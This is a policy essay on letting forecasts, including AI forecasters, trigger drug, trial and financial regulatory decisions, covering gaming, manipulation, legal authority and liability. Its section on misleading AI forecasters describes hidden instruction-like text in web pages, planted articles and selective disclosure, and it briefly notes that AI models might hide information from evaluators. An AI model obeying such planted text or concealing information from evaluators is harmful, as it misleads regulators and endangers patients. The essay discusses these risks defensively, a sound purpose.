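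The Fed eventually agreed to disclose its stress-test models, as the banks had wanted. GAO (2024), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that Fed officials were trying to balance openness against the risk of weakening the test. In December 2024 the Fed promised to publish its models for comment, and banking groups sued it the same month. Its formal proposal, issued in October 2025, would require the Fed to publish full documentation of the models every year and invite comment on the scenarios and on any major change to the models.

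Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that the proposals would lead to an "ossified exercise." Something like that happened almost immediately, at least for a year. In February 2026, over Barr's dissent, the Federal Reserve (2026) froze existing buffers until 2027 so that it could base new ones on models the public had commented on. In June, Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' total capital had fallen less in the simulated recession than in any test since 2020. New buffers would therefore probably have been lower overall, so the freeze may not have weakened the banks, but it left their requirements based on old information.

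The Fed adopted its final stress test rules on September 30 by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Starting in 2028, it will average each bank's two latest results, which it expects to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. Averaging makes planning easier, but if a bank suddenly becomes riskier, its capital requirement will reflect only half the effect in the first year.

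The new rules also include a modest defence against gaming. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. A portfolio arranged to survive one shock may do badly in the other. *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reported in December that the banking groups had withdrawn their lawsuit. Nobody will know for some years whether Barr was right about gaming.

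A regulator could also publish only part of the rule, for example that the limit on serious harm is between 1% and 3%. A cautious company would then aim for 1%. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies this kind of partial disclosure and proves that choosing the best set of possible rules to reveal can be computationally very hard. A hidden legal limit would also be unfair to companies trying to comply, and it could conflict with a regulator's duty to explain its decisions.

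Regulators would probably do better to publish the model and the threshold but hide part of the test. The Fed could take its snapshot of a bank's loans before revealing that year's stress-test scenario. A drug regulator could require a company to commit to a trial plan before the regulator picks which of several published models to judge it with. Companies could still prepare for all the models, but they would gain less by exploiting the quirks of one and would find the result harder to predict.

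### Moving a market price

If a prediction market triggers drug approvals, a company can buy contracts on its own drug until the price reaches the approval threshold. This costs least when few people trade, and most individual drugs would probably attract few traders.

Hanson designed an automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule, for such markets. It always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. If it starts at 50% and its sponsor is willing to lose up to *S* dollars, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* when the true chance is *p* loses, on average,

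(*S* / ln 2) × [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

Suppose *S* is $100,000, a drug has an 85% chance of being good, and the law requires approval at a price of 90%. A company that pushes the price to 92% has to put up about $91,000. If the drug turns out to be good, the company gets its stake back plus about $11,000. Otherwise it loses the stake. Its expected loss is about $3,900, which is tiny compared with possible sales in the billions.

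Hanson argues that manipulation gives other traders a way to make money, since anyone who knows that the right price is 85% can bet against the company. He has some evidence from *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), in which he, Oprea and Porter paid some participants in a laboratory market to push the price up. The others adjusted for this, and the price was about as accurate as it would have been otherwise.

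In the drug example, though, whoever corrects the price also expects to earn only about $3,900, which wouldn't pay for many hours of a pharmacologist's time. Manipulators can also be persistent. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2016) found that one trader placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney on Intrade, a betting site, in the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential election. The trader lost about $4 million, and may have been trying to manipulate the price, hedging, or just very confident.

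A larger subsidy would help, since both the cost of manipulation and the reward for correcting it grow with *S*. But for the company in the example to lose $1 million on average, the sponsor would have to risk about $26 million on one drug. For 50 drugs a year, that comes to about $1.3 billion. The regulator could instead limit how much each person may bet and check traders' identities. That would make it harder for a company to trade openly, but the company could still trade through friends, and the rules would also limit the experts who might correct the price.

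A company's statisticians may know unpublished trial results, and their bets would make the price more accurate, which is why Hanson wants insiders to trade. But outsiders may refuse to bet against people who already know the results, reducing trading in the market. Insiders may also be able to profit from causing harm, since an employee who bets that a trial will fail has a reason to sabotage it.

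Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, used the agency's internal records to trade shares before its decisions on drug approvals became public. He made more than $3 million and in 2012 received a five-year prison sentence. A contract on a single drug would have been more useful to him than shares, because other news about the company wouldn't affect it. Banning officials and employees from trading is the obvious response, but it would exclude many of the people who know most about the drug.

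### Misleading an AI forecaster

AI forecasters usually search the web for recent information, and anyone can publish on the web. A company could pay for many favorable articles or set up websites that seem independent. Someone could also hide text in a web page that an AI system may treat as an instruction. Little has depended on AI forecasts so far, so people have had little reason to attack the systems that make them. Their success in contests therefore isn't good evidence that they could resist manipulation.

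A company can manipulate a forecast without publishing anything false. If it has run six small studies, it can announce the four with favorable results and omit the other two. Checking a claim against several sources doesn't help a forecaster if they all rely on the same press release. AI models from different developers may also make the same mistake if they use the same articles.

The regulator could let the forecaster use only verified sources, such as trial registries and the company's full application, with penalties for leaving out a study. But the forecaster could then miss a real warning that appears elsewhere first, such as a doctor's report of an unusual reaction. As a compromise, the regulator could let outside information stop or delay an approval but never help a drug get approved. Competitors would then have a reason to spread misleading reports about a drug, so someone would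 have to investigate bad news quickly.

The regulator could also rerun each forecast several times, leaving out a different source each time. If a drug passes at 91% but drops to 86% without one news article, an inspector should read that article before the approval takes effect. This check would be easy to run for many forecasts, though it would miss a campaign spread over dozens of pages.

Abaluck expects that frontier AI developers or their models may hide information from the evaluators. He proposes audits of the records and penalties that could include losing permission to train new models.

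## Does the law allow a forecast to make the decision?

Even a forecast that nobody could manipulate would need legal authority to approve a drug. In the United States, the FDA can't grant that authority, because Congress has specified what evidence an approval requires and who has to judge it. Congress could amend the law, and the Constitution would probably allow it. Letting a forecast start a trial would take a much smaller change, and the FDA might be able to make most of it alone.

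### What the drug statute requires

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* gives seven grounds for refusing to approve a new drug. One is a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug will have the effect its maker claims. In most of U.S. administrative law, "substantial evidence" describes how much evidence an agency needs, but the drug statute also specifies the kind. It requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations," by qualified experts. Such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from these investigations that the drug will work as claimed.

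A forecast isn't a clinical investigation, however accurate it is. If Model M gave a drug a 99% chance of working, and 99% of such drugs did work, the company still wouldn't have the evidence it needs. According to FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, researchers run these investigations to separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as the placebo effect or a disease that improves by itself. A model trained on old trials can use results from other drugs, but nobody has yet tested the new one this way.

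A company can avoid the approval process if experts generally recognise its drug as safe and effective, but the Supreme Court said in Weinberger v. Hynson (1973) that this consensus must rest on substantial evidence. So even if every pharmacologist in the country trusted Model M, the company would still have to run trials. If the FDA rejected the drug, a favourable forecast ordinarily wouldn't get the company a hearing about effectiveness, because under FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 4* the request must be supported by well-controlled clinical studies.

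The statute leaves one opening for forecasts by letting the FDA accept a single good trial together with "confirmatory evidence," a term it doesn't define. The agency could argue that a well-validated forecast is confirmatory evidence and let it replace a second trial. This would be a fairly modest use of forecasting, but it might still be challenged in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 Loper Bright decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

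Congress would have to change both the definition of substantial evidence and who decides for a forecast to trigger approval automatically. Under current law, approval depends on what the Secretary of Health and Human Services "finds," and the Secretary has delegated this job to the FDA. An automatic trigger would replace that finding with a number. The FDA's draft guidance on AI can't make these changes because guidance can't amend a statute.

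Congress would also have to decide what to do about the other grounds for refusal, which include poor manufacturing, a misleading label and missing patent information. A forecast of how patients will fare can't show whether a factory is clean, so somebody would still have to inspect it. An approval that looked automatic might therefore be delayed for months until an inspector was available.

Automatic refusals would be harder to arrange than automatic approvals. Within 180 days of an application, the Secretary has to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, and the FDA can't issue a refusal until the company has had that chance. As this part of the law stands, a low forecast could trigger the offer of a hearing but not the refusal itself.

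Taking a drug off the market quickly is harder still. The Secretary can suspend an approval at once if there is an "imminent hazard to the public health," but the U.S. Code forbids the Secretary to delegate this power, even to a senior FDA official. This is a problem for supporters of automatic triggers, because a fast response to a sudden run of deaths would be very valuable.

The law for medical devices is looser and allows the FDA to rely on other "valid scientific evidence" when it is sufficient. According to Marks, the FDA decided in 2011 that a Medtronic pacemaker was safe to use in MRI scanners based on simulation data alone. Congress could write a similar standard for drugs, though heat and electric currents in a wire are much easier to simulate than a disease.

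### Why trial starts need less change

A drug trial can start by default after 30 days, so the statute doesn't require a finding that the drug works, or even that the trial is safe. But a forecast wouldn't replace the animal studies, because the statute requires data from earlier tests.

FDA regulations already let a trial begin before the 30 days are up if the agency tells the company it may. The FDA could amend those regulations so that a computer sends the message whenever Model M's forecast is below 2%. Nobody has tested in court whether a computer can give this permission, but it would not be replacing a finding that the FDA is required to make.

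An automatic hold would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. The Secretary has to determine that the drug poses an unreasonable risk, taking into account the researchers' qualifications, the trial's design, the disease and the volunteers' health. A model that used only data on the molecule would leave out most of these factors. The statute also permits holds for other reasons that the Secretary sets by regulation, so the FDA could make a high forecast one of them. But it would still have to make a "determination" and give the company written notice of the specific information behind it.

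The FDA could reduce the legal risk by sending any application with a forecast above 2% to a named official, who must decide on a hold before the 30 days end. That would give up some automation, but the official could focus on the applications with a high forecast risk.

### Laws that take effect on a finding

If Congress made a forecast decisive, opponents would probably argue that it had violated the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand to others the lawmaking power the Constitution gives it. The Supreme Court has long applied this doctrine leniently.

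In Field v. Clark (1892), importers challenged a tariff law that let sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods enter free of duty. The law told the President to suspend this exemption for any country whose duties on American products he considered unequal and unreasonable. The Court repeated that Congress can't delegate legislative power, but upheld the law because Congress had already decided what would happen and the President only determined whether the condition for it was met.

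In J.W. Hampton v. United States (1928), the Court went further and upheld a law that let the President raise or lower tariffs by up to half to make up for differences in production costs at home and abroad. An importer of barium dioxide had objected after the President raised the duty from four cents a pound to six. The Court held that Congress may give such powers if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for using them. Equalising costs met that test, although officials had to estimate what foreign factories were spending.

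A forecast-based rule looks much like these laws. Congress would choose the outcome, the threshold and the legal effect, and the model's forecast would determine whether the condition was met. The rule would arguably leave officials less discretion than the tariff law did, since reading off a percentage takes far less judgment than deciding whether another country is "unreasonable". But unlike the tariffs and costs in these laws, which already exist, the event being forecast may never happen.

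### Budget cuts triggered by a forecast

Congress tried a forecast-based rule on a very large scale in 1985. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, named after three senators, set a maximum federal deficit for each year and lowered it in steps to zero by 1991. As the judges explained in *Synar v. United States* (1986), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the process worked like this:

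1. The directors of the White House budget office and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) jointly estimated the coming year's deficit.
2. If the estimate exceeded the maximum by more than a permitted margin, they calculated the necessary cuts, programme by programme, under rules in the Act.
3. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reviewed their report and issued his own figures.
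4. The President had to order exactly the cuts in the Comptroller General's report, and they took effect after a set time unless Congress acted first.

The President had no power to change the numbers. The first order, issued on February 1, 1986, was due to cancel that year's cost-of-living increase for retired federal workers. Their union sued, as did twelve members of Congress who had voted against the Act.

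The three judges, including Antonin Scalia, thought Congress could lawfully delegate the estimates. They gave this view only as guidance for the Supreme Court, because a different fault in the law was enough to decide the case. The Comptroller General was carrying out a law, which is the executive branch's job, but he wasn't independent of Congress, which could remove him from office. President Reagan said in his *Statement on the United States District Court Decision* that he had raised the same concern when he signed the bill.

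The Supreme Court agreed in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) and left the delegation question open. Defenders of the Act had described the Comptroller General's task as essentially mechanical. The Court replied that he had to interpret the Act and make judgements about the facts, which is what officials do when they execute a law. On that reasoning, whoever controls Model M would be exercising executive power even if the model produced the number, so Congress couldn't put its own auditors in charge of the model.

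The ruling didn't end the cuts. Under a fallback in the law, Congress would vote on the cuts itself if a court struck down the reporting process. Congress used this fallback in July 1986 to reaffirm the first round. In 1987, it repaired the automatic process by making the White House budget office responsible for the final estimate, and it postponed the zero-deficit target to 1993.

This solved the constitutional problem but made the incentives worse. The budget director works for the President, who usually doesn't want sudden cuts to his own programmes, and an optimistic growth forecast was an easy way to avoid them. CBO could publish a more pessimistic estimate, but it no longer had any legal effect. The table shows the deficits that the law allowed and the actual deficits, in billions of dollars.

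| Fiscal year | Original maximum | Maximum after 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |

Optimism explains only part of this. The 1986 fiscal year had already begun when the Act passed, and a recession and the rescue of failed savings banks added to the 1990 deficit. Budget forecasts also change a lot even when forecasters are honest. In early 1986, for example, CBO told Congress that the outlook had "improved dramatically since last summer."

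The Act also required a check of only the forecast deficit. Once a year's estimate passed that check, nobody had to make up the difference if the actual deficit was larger. Congress took advantage by moving a military payday into the previous fiscal year after that year's estimate was final. In 1990 it replaced the deficit targets with limits on spending, which it could control directly.

A drug rule could easily repeat this mistake. An FDA commissioner under pressure to speed up approvals might choose the more optimistic of two defensible models. If the law didn't require anyone to compare the model's forecasts with what happened to patients, the commissioner would face no consequences for that choice. Congress could require a stricter threshold whenever past forecasts had been too optimistic, a safeguard the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act lacked.

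### Private models and the delegation argument

Many of the best forecasting systems belong to companies. Courts are more suspicious when Congress gives power to private parties, who may have their own interests. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry.

FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) shows how much private involvement the Court will accept. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. Every quarter, a private non-profit company projects how much the fund will need, which helps determine what percentage of their revenue the telephone companies pay. The figures take effect if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does nothing within 14 days, so this is a presumptive default based on a private forecast.

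The Court upheld it by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the private company only advises, because the FCC makes the rules for the calculation and can reject the result. Opponents had complained that the FCC approved the company's results without real scrutiny. The ruling suggests that a company could run Model M if FDA officials had real power to reject its result. A trigger with no override would be harder to defend, especially if the law adopted whatever version the company was currently selling, because the company could then change who gets permission by releasing an update. But US rules relied on private credit ratings for decades, so courts might be more tolerant than the doctrine suggests.

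The regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that machine learning fits into existing US administrative law. According to Marks's summary, they think a system's objective function can serve as the intelligible principle required for delegation. Every machine-learning system has an objective function, which states mathematically what it is trained to achieve, such as the smallest error in predicting serious harm. Coglianese and Lehr also compare algorithms to measuring instruments such as thermometers, which agencies have always used without being accused of delegating power to them.

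The law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron disagree. They doubt that an objective function resembles an intelligible principle. More broadly, they object that Congress delegates power to agencies because agencies have expertise, and an agency that defers to software it can't explain isn't using that expertise. Marks mostly sides with them. He points out that nobody worries that a company that makes measuring rulers will take over a decision, but it seems reasonable to worry that the maker of a model will.

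Coglianese and Lehr seem to have the better argument about the Constitution, at least if Congress sets the threshold and defines the harm. Current doctrine lets agencies regulate "in the public interest," which is much vaguer than "below 2%." But the comparison to a thermometer goes too far, because whoever builds Model M has to decide whether a missing follow-up visit counts as a possible injury and how far to trust data from another country. These are judgements about safety, and they can move a forecast across the threshold. The FDA should make them itself and publish them, even if a company writes the code.

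### Giving reasons

US agencies have to explain their decisions. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. A court can set aside a decision that fails this test as "arbitrary and capricious."

An automatic trigger could satisfy this duty without helping the company. If the legal limit is 2% and the forecast is 2.4%, the regulator can truthfully say it refused the trial because the forecast was above the limit. This is a complete legal reason, just as a missed deadline is. But the company doesn't learn whether the problem is the dose, the choice of patients or a resemblance to some earlier drug, so it doesn't know what to fix or dispute.

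*Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, by the computer scientist L. Karl Branting (2020), describes a similar problem in courts. Models can predict many rulings from the text of a case, but they often rely on word frequencies and other patterns unrelated to its merits. An explanation generated afterwards may mislead people about how the model reached its answer. Branting proposes using one model to predict legally relevant facts and a second, more transparent step to derive the outcome from them. For disputes over internet addresses, his team trained separate models to detect 46 such facts, including whether an address contains someone's whole trademark.

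A drug model could work the same way. It might first forecast the highest concentration of the drug in the blood and the likely rise in liver enzymes, and then use a published formula to calculate the risk of serious harm from these. The company could challenge the enzyme forecast with its own data. But the model could use only the steps its designers understood, which may make it less accurate than one that could use any pattern.

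A company also needs to see the model. Agencies sometimes refuse requests for information by claiming that its release would reveal their internal deliberations. Marks describes a 2006 case in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made this claim about a computer model of pollution controls. The court rejected the claim because it considered the model a tool for finding facts. A private developer could still object that its code is a trade secret, so a regulator should settle the terms of disclosure before buying a model.

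### How courts review a model

Judges usually defer to agencies' scientific predictions. In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC (1983), the Supreme Court told courts to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. That makes it hard to win a case by showing that another model would have been slightly better.

But judges do intervene when a model plainly doesn't suit the case. In Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA (1994), a federal appeals court rejected the EPA's use of a general model of how pollutants spread through the air, because the agency couldn't justify applying it to an industrial chemical whose behavior didn't match the model's assumptions. A drug company could make the same argument if the FDA used a model trained on small molecules to judge a gene therapy. An automatic rule would produce more of these cases, because nobody would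 check whether the model was suitable before its forecast took effect.

Court review is also more likely to correct wrongful refusals than wrongful permissions, because courts will hear many more challenges to refusals. Under the U.S. Code, a company can appeal if the FDA refuses or withdraws approval, but patients have no matching right to appeal an approval. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the FDA's rules for the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it hadn't shown that the rules injured them. If the FDA adjusted its model after each case it lost, the forecasts would gradually become more lenient.

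### When an update becomes a new rule

Before a US agency adopts a binding rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Courts look at how an agency uses its model, even if the agency calls it a policy or a tool to avoid these steps.

The leading case began when McLouth Steel asked the EPA to take sludge from its Michigan steelworks off the agency's list of hazardous wastes. The EPA ran a model that predicted how far toxic substances would spread through groundwater to a nearby well. The model predicted too much lead and cadmium, and the EPA refused. The EPA said the model was only one of many tools and didn't bind the agency.

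In *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Lee M. Thomas*, the court held that the model was a binding rule and that the EPA hadn't given the public proper notice of it (Williams, 1988). The EPA had departed from the model's predictions in four of about 100 final decisions. In three of these, someone had entered faulty data, and in the fourth, the company still had to test each batch of waste with the model. The EPA had never seriously reconsidered the model and had refused to hear another steel company's criticism of it.

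Under a presumptive default, a court may well treat Model M's forecast as binding if FDA officials can override it but never do. *Agency Policy Statements*, a 1992 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, says that a document binds in practice if the agency treats it as settling the question. The banks that sued over the Federal Reserve's secret stress-test models made a similar complaint.

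*Richard A. Batterton v. F. Ray Marshall* (Bazelon, 1980) concerns an update to a statistical method. Congress had created an emergency jobs programme that distributed money according to local unemployment. The Labor Department then changed how it calculated unemployment, without asking for public comment, and Maryland estimated that its share of the money had fallen significantly. The department said it had only changed how it gathered data.

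Judge Bazelon disagreed. Because the formula for distributing the money was fixed, the department's only discretion was in choosing the statistical method. That choice determined who got the money, so the department had to invite comments before changing the method. A forecast-based drug rule would have the same structure, with a fixed threshold and one adjustable part. The Bureau of Reclamation's switch to a newer reference period for river flows looks uncomfortably similar.

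The FDA could take comments once on a procedure for updating Model M, since it would be absurd to invite them every time the model was retrained on another trial. For example, the procedure might require the FDA to retrain the model each January on all completed trials, using the same code, and to adopt the new version only if it passes a published test. Retraining would then apply the rule, whereas a new type of model or a new definition of harm would change it. No court has ruled on exactly this arrangement, but it follows the reasoning in both cases.

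The public must also be able to comment on the data. One court found that the EPA had broken its rulemaking procedure by finalising a rule on metal smelters without letting the public comment on its economic forecast data (Environmental Law Reporter, 1982). A year later, another court accepted a disputed assumption in an EPA model of oil refineries but criticised the agency for adding information too late for useful comment (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983).

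All this often takes more than a year for a major rule. AI developers may release several models in that period, so the legally approved version would usually be out of date. Agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause, such as a dangerous error in the current model. Marks thinks the delay is worth it when a model would replace clinical trials, because the public has more chance to find mistakes. He is probably right about new models, but the FDA should be able to switch off a faulty one the same day.

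### Europe's rules on automated decisions

The European Union's best-known rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and national or EU laws with suitable safeguards.

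The EU's highest court read Article 22 broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Having a person make the final decision therefore doesn't avoid Article 22 if that person nearly always follows the forecast.

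Article 22 of the GDPR would have little effect on drug approvals, because it covers individuals and most applicants are companies. But if a model alone determined which trial volunteers had to stay in hospital overnight, those volunteers might have a claim. The GDPR also has stricter conditions for automated decisions that use health data.

Governments have been loosening these rules. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits automated decisions as long as people can find out about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it instead.

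The EU's clinical trials regulation is a bigger obstacle to automatic trial starts, although it doesn't mention automation. It requires several qualified people, along with at least one layperson, to assess each application together. Tacit authorisation can replace a country's final decision, but only after people have done the assessment. A member state couldn't remove this requirement for its own trials, because the regulation applies throughout the EU.

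Germany has a general rule on automated administrative decisions that covers companies as well as individuals. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. A computer can calculate a fee, for example, but can't decide whether to make an exception for someone. The section doesn't stop a legislature from removing that discretion, even for something as complicated as drug safety, by enacting a rule that a forecast below 2% means permission.

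France limits which algorithms can make administrative decisions on their own. In June 2018, its Constitutional Council upheld a law allowing some of these decisions to be based only on an algorithm. It noted that people must be able to appeal to an official, and that the authority must understand the system well enough to explain in detail how it handled their case. The Council concluded that an authority can't base decisions solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

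This still allows machine learning. An agency could train a model, test it, freeze it and use it for a year, then repeat the process with new data, but it couldn't let the model adjust itself after every case. The same restriction would make sense for drug forecasts even if no constitutional court required it, since nobody can validate a model that changes during the test.

### Australia's two answers

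In an Australian case, the more basic question was whether a computer's output is legally a decision. In 2014 the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a computer-generated letter. He understood it to mean that if he paid about A$839,000 by a certain date, he would owe no further interest. He paid on time, but the tax office then said the letter was a mistake and asked for the interest.

In 2018 the Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and no official had done so. The dissenting judge thought the law had to keep up with how government works, and that people should be able to rely on such letters. Under the majority's view, a company that started a trial after a computer sent it a permission might later learn that the permission was never valid.

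Legislatures can easily authorize computer programs to make regulatory decisions, and Australia has already done so for medicines. Its Therapeutic Goods Act lets the head of the health department arrange for programs to make decisions under the Act, and those decisions legally count as the department head's own. Companies can use an electronic system to bring low-risk products such as vitamins to market without a full evaluation beforehand, by certifying that the products meet the requirements. The system doesn't use forecasts, but the Act already provides most of the legal authority that a forecasting system would need.

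Australia also has the clearest warning about using an estimate without legal authority, the Robodebt scheme. The government calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. The law based payments on what people earned each fortnight, so many of the debts were wrong. In 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated this way. A royal commission in 2023 recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with clear explanations and a way to seek review. From December 10, 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law will have to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make significant decisions about people. This rule doesn't require that the law governing those decisions allow an estimate in place of a fact.

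## Who answers for a wrong decision?

Suppose the law lets a forecast from Model M authorize a drug trial unless an official overrides it within two weeks. When a company applies to test a new drug, the model forecasts a 1.4% risk of serious harm, below the 2% limit, and the official doesn't intervene. Two volunteers then suffer liver failure. Investigators find that the model had data from only four earlier trials of similar drugs, and that the company had left out a rat study showing liver damage. With that study, the forecast would have been 3%.

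Several groups of people had a part in this wrongful permission.

| Who | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Whether a forecast could start a trial, and who pays for injuries | That some permitted trials would hurt people, but not which |
| Agency | The 2% limit, the choice of model and the data companies must submit | How many forecasts had few similar trials behind them |
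| Validator | The test cases and the pass mark | That the test included almost no drugs of this type |
| Supplier | The training data, the code and the warnings to users | That this forecast relied on four trials |
| Company | The contents of its application | That the rat study existed |
| Official | Whether to override within two weeks | Only what the application and the forecast showed |

The company looks most at fault, because nobody else knew about the rat study. But the agency could have refused to let a forecast trigger the decision when it was based on so few similar trials, and the validator could have recommended that it do so. The official was the last person who could have stopped the trial, but probably had the least reason to suspect a problem.

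Even if everyone does their job, some trials will hurt people. If the agency permits 500 trials a year with an average risk of 1%, about five will cause serious harm. That doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong. Whoever set the limit at 2% accepted those injuries in advance and should have to defend that choice.

People who want someone to "answer" for a wrong decision may want different things. The injured volunteers may want an explanation of why the trial went ahead, compensation, or punishment for whoever was responsible. They may also want the agency to correct the mistake by stopping this trial and any others with the same fault. A government can provide one of these without the others, and years can pass between them, as happened with the Robodebt scheme.

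### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a failure of automated administration rather than forecasting, since it estimated what people had earned in the past. It averaged annual income from tax records, so someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had claimed benefits while out of work and truthfully reported no income, the system would flag an overpayment.

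The person then had to explain the difference or end up with a debt, which the government collected from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

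A complaint rarely helped anyone except the person who made it. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the letters didn't explain how the government had calculated the debt, so people had trouble showing that it was wrong. Some appealed to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt. The government carried on despite these decisions and legal advice that the method was unlawful. The national Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* later found that an official had intentionally misled that inquiry.

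The public got a full explanation only in July 2023, from the royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. By then the government had ended the scheme and refunded or cancelled debts.

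Compensation took longer. A first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence, which led to a second settlement of A$475 million that the court approved in June 2026. About 125,000 claimants will share it, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). They will receive an average of about A$3,500 each after the lawsuit's funder takes A$35 million. Services Australia expects the simplest payments to begin between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about thirteen years after the scheme began.

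There has been even less punishment. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes its reasoning that it could neither impose a sanction nor provide a remedy. The commission later investigated and found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was the official who misled the Ombudsman, and the other had misled a government department while it was preparing the proposal for cabinet. The commission referred neither to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Its investigation had produced important admissions, but they couldn't be used in a criminal court.

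Robodebt shows that a government can lose case after case and keep using the same faulty method, because each case concerns only one person. It provides little evidence about how accurate a forecasting system would be. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important tribunal rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention. A forecast-based rule should go further. If an appeal reveals a fault in Model M, the agency should have to find and recheck every other decision that the fault could have changed.

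### When the US government has to pay

In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government when its employees negligently injure them, if a private person would be liable for the same conduct. The Act has a large exception for "discretionary" functions, which protects officials' policy judgments, even bad ones.

The Supreme Court explained the limits of this exception in *Berkovitz by Berkovitz v. U.S.* (1988). In 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz took a dose of oral polio vaccine and caught polio from it. The disease left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family sued over the government's decisions to license the vaccine and to release the batch that contained his dose.

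The Court asked whether the officials had any choice. If a law, regulation or agency policy required them to follow a specific course of action, they had no discretion for the exception to protect. If they had a choice, the exception protected their decision only if it involved a judgment about public policy. So the family could sue if officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data, or without deciding whether it met the safety standards. The family could also sue over the batch if, as it claimed, agency policy forbade the release of any failing batch and officials had knowingly released one. The Court didn't rule on whether any of this had happened, because it was deciding only whether the case could continue.

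The Court left open what would happen if officials had checked the vaccine against the standards but got the answer wrong. The family argued that this check was a matter of objective science, while the government called it policy judgment. One of the standards shows why they could disagree. Laboratory staff injected monkeys with the vaccine, and a "comparative analysis" had to show that it was no more likely to cause paralysis than a reference vaccine. The test seems numerical, but someone has to decide what a fair comparison is.

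An automatic trigger would probably widen the government's liability for procedural mistakes. Suppose the rule requires staff to run version 4 of Model M on a complete set of animal studies. If they run version 3, or accept an application with a required study missing, they have broken a mandatory instruction. An injured volunteer would still have to show that the mistake changed the decision. If version 4 would also have forecast a risk below 2%, the trial would have gone ahead anyway.

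If staff follow the rule correctly but the forecast is bad, the volunteer would have a much weaker case, because the choice of model and the 2% limit would probably count as policy judgments. As Richards shows in *Federal Tort Claims Act Reader*, the Act also bars claims over the actions of employees who use due care in carrying out a statute or regulation, even an invalid one. The injured volunteer might therefore get nothing from the government, even if everyone agreed that the forecast was bad.

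Suing over a human reviewer's judgment is hard too, so volunteers might not lose much. But they could lose the type of claim the Court left open in Berkovitz, because no official would be checking the drug against a safety standard. That would leave only the validator's work to challenge. If a regulation allowed a model at most one error in 470 test cases and a government validator miscounted, the miscount would look like a mistake of fact. If the regulation required only "adequate" performance, the government could again call the decision a policy judgment. No court has ruled on a rule like this.

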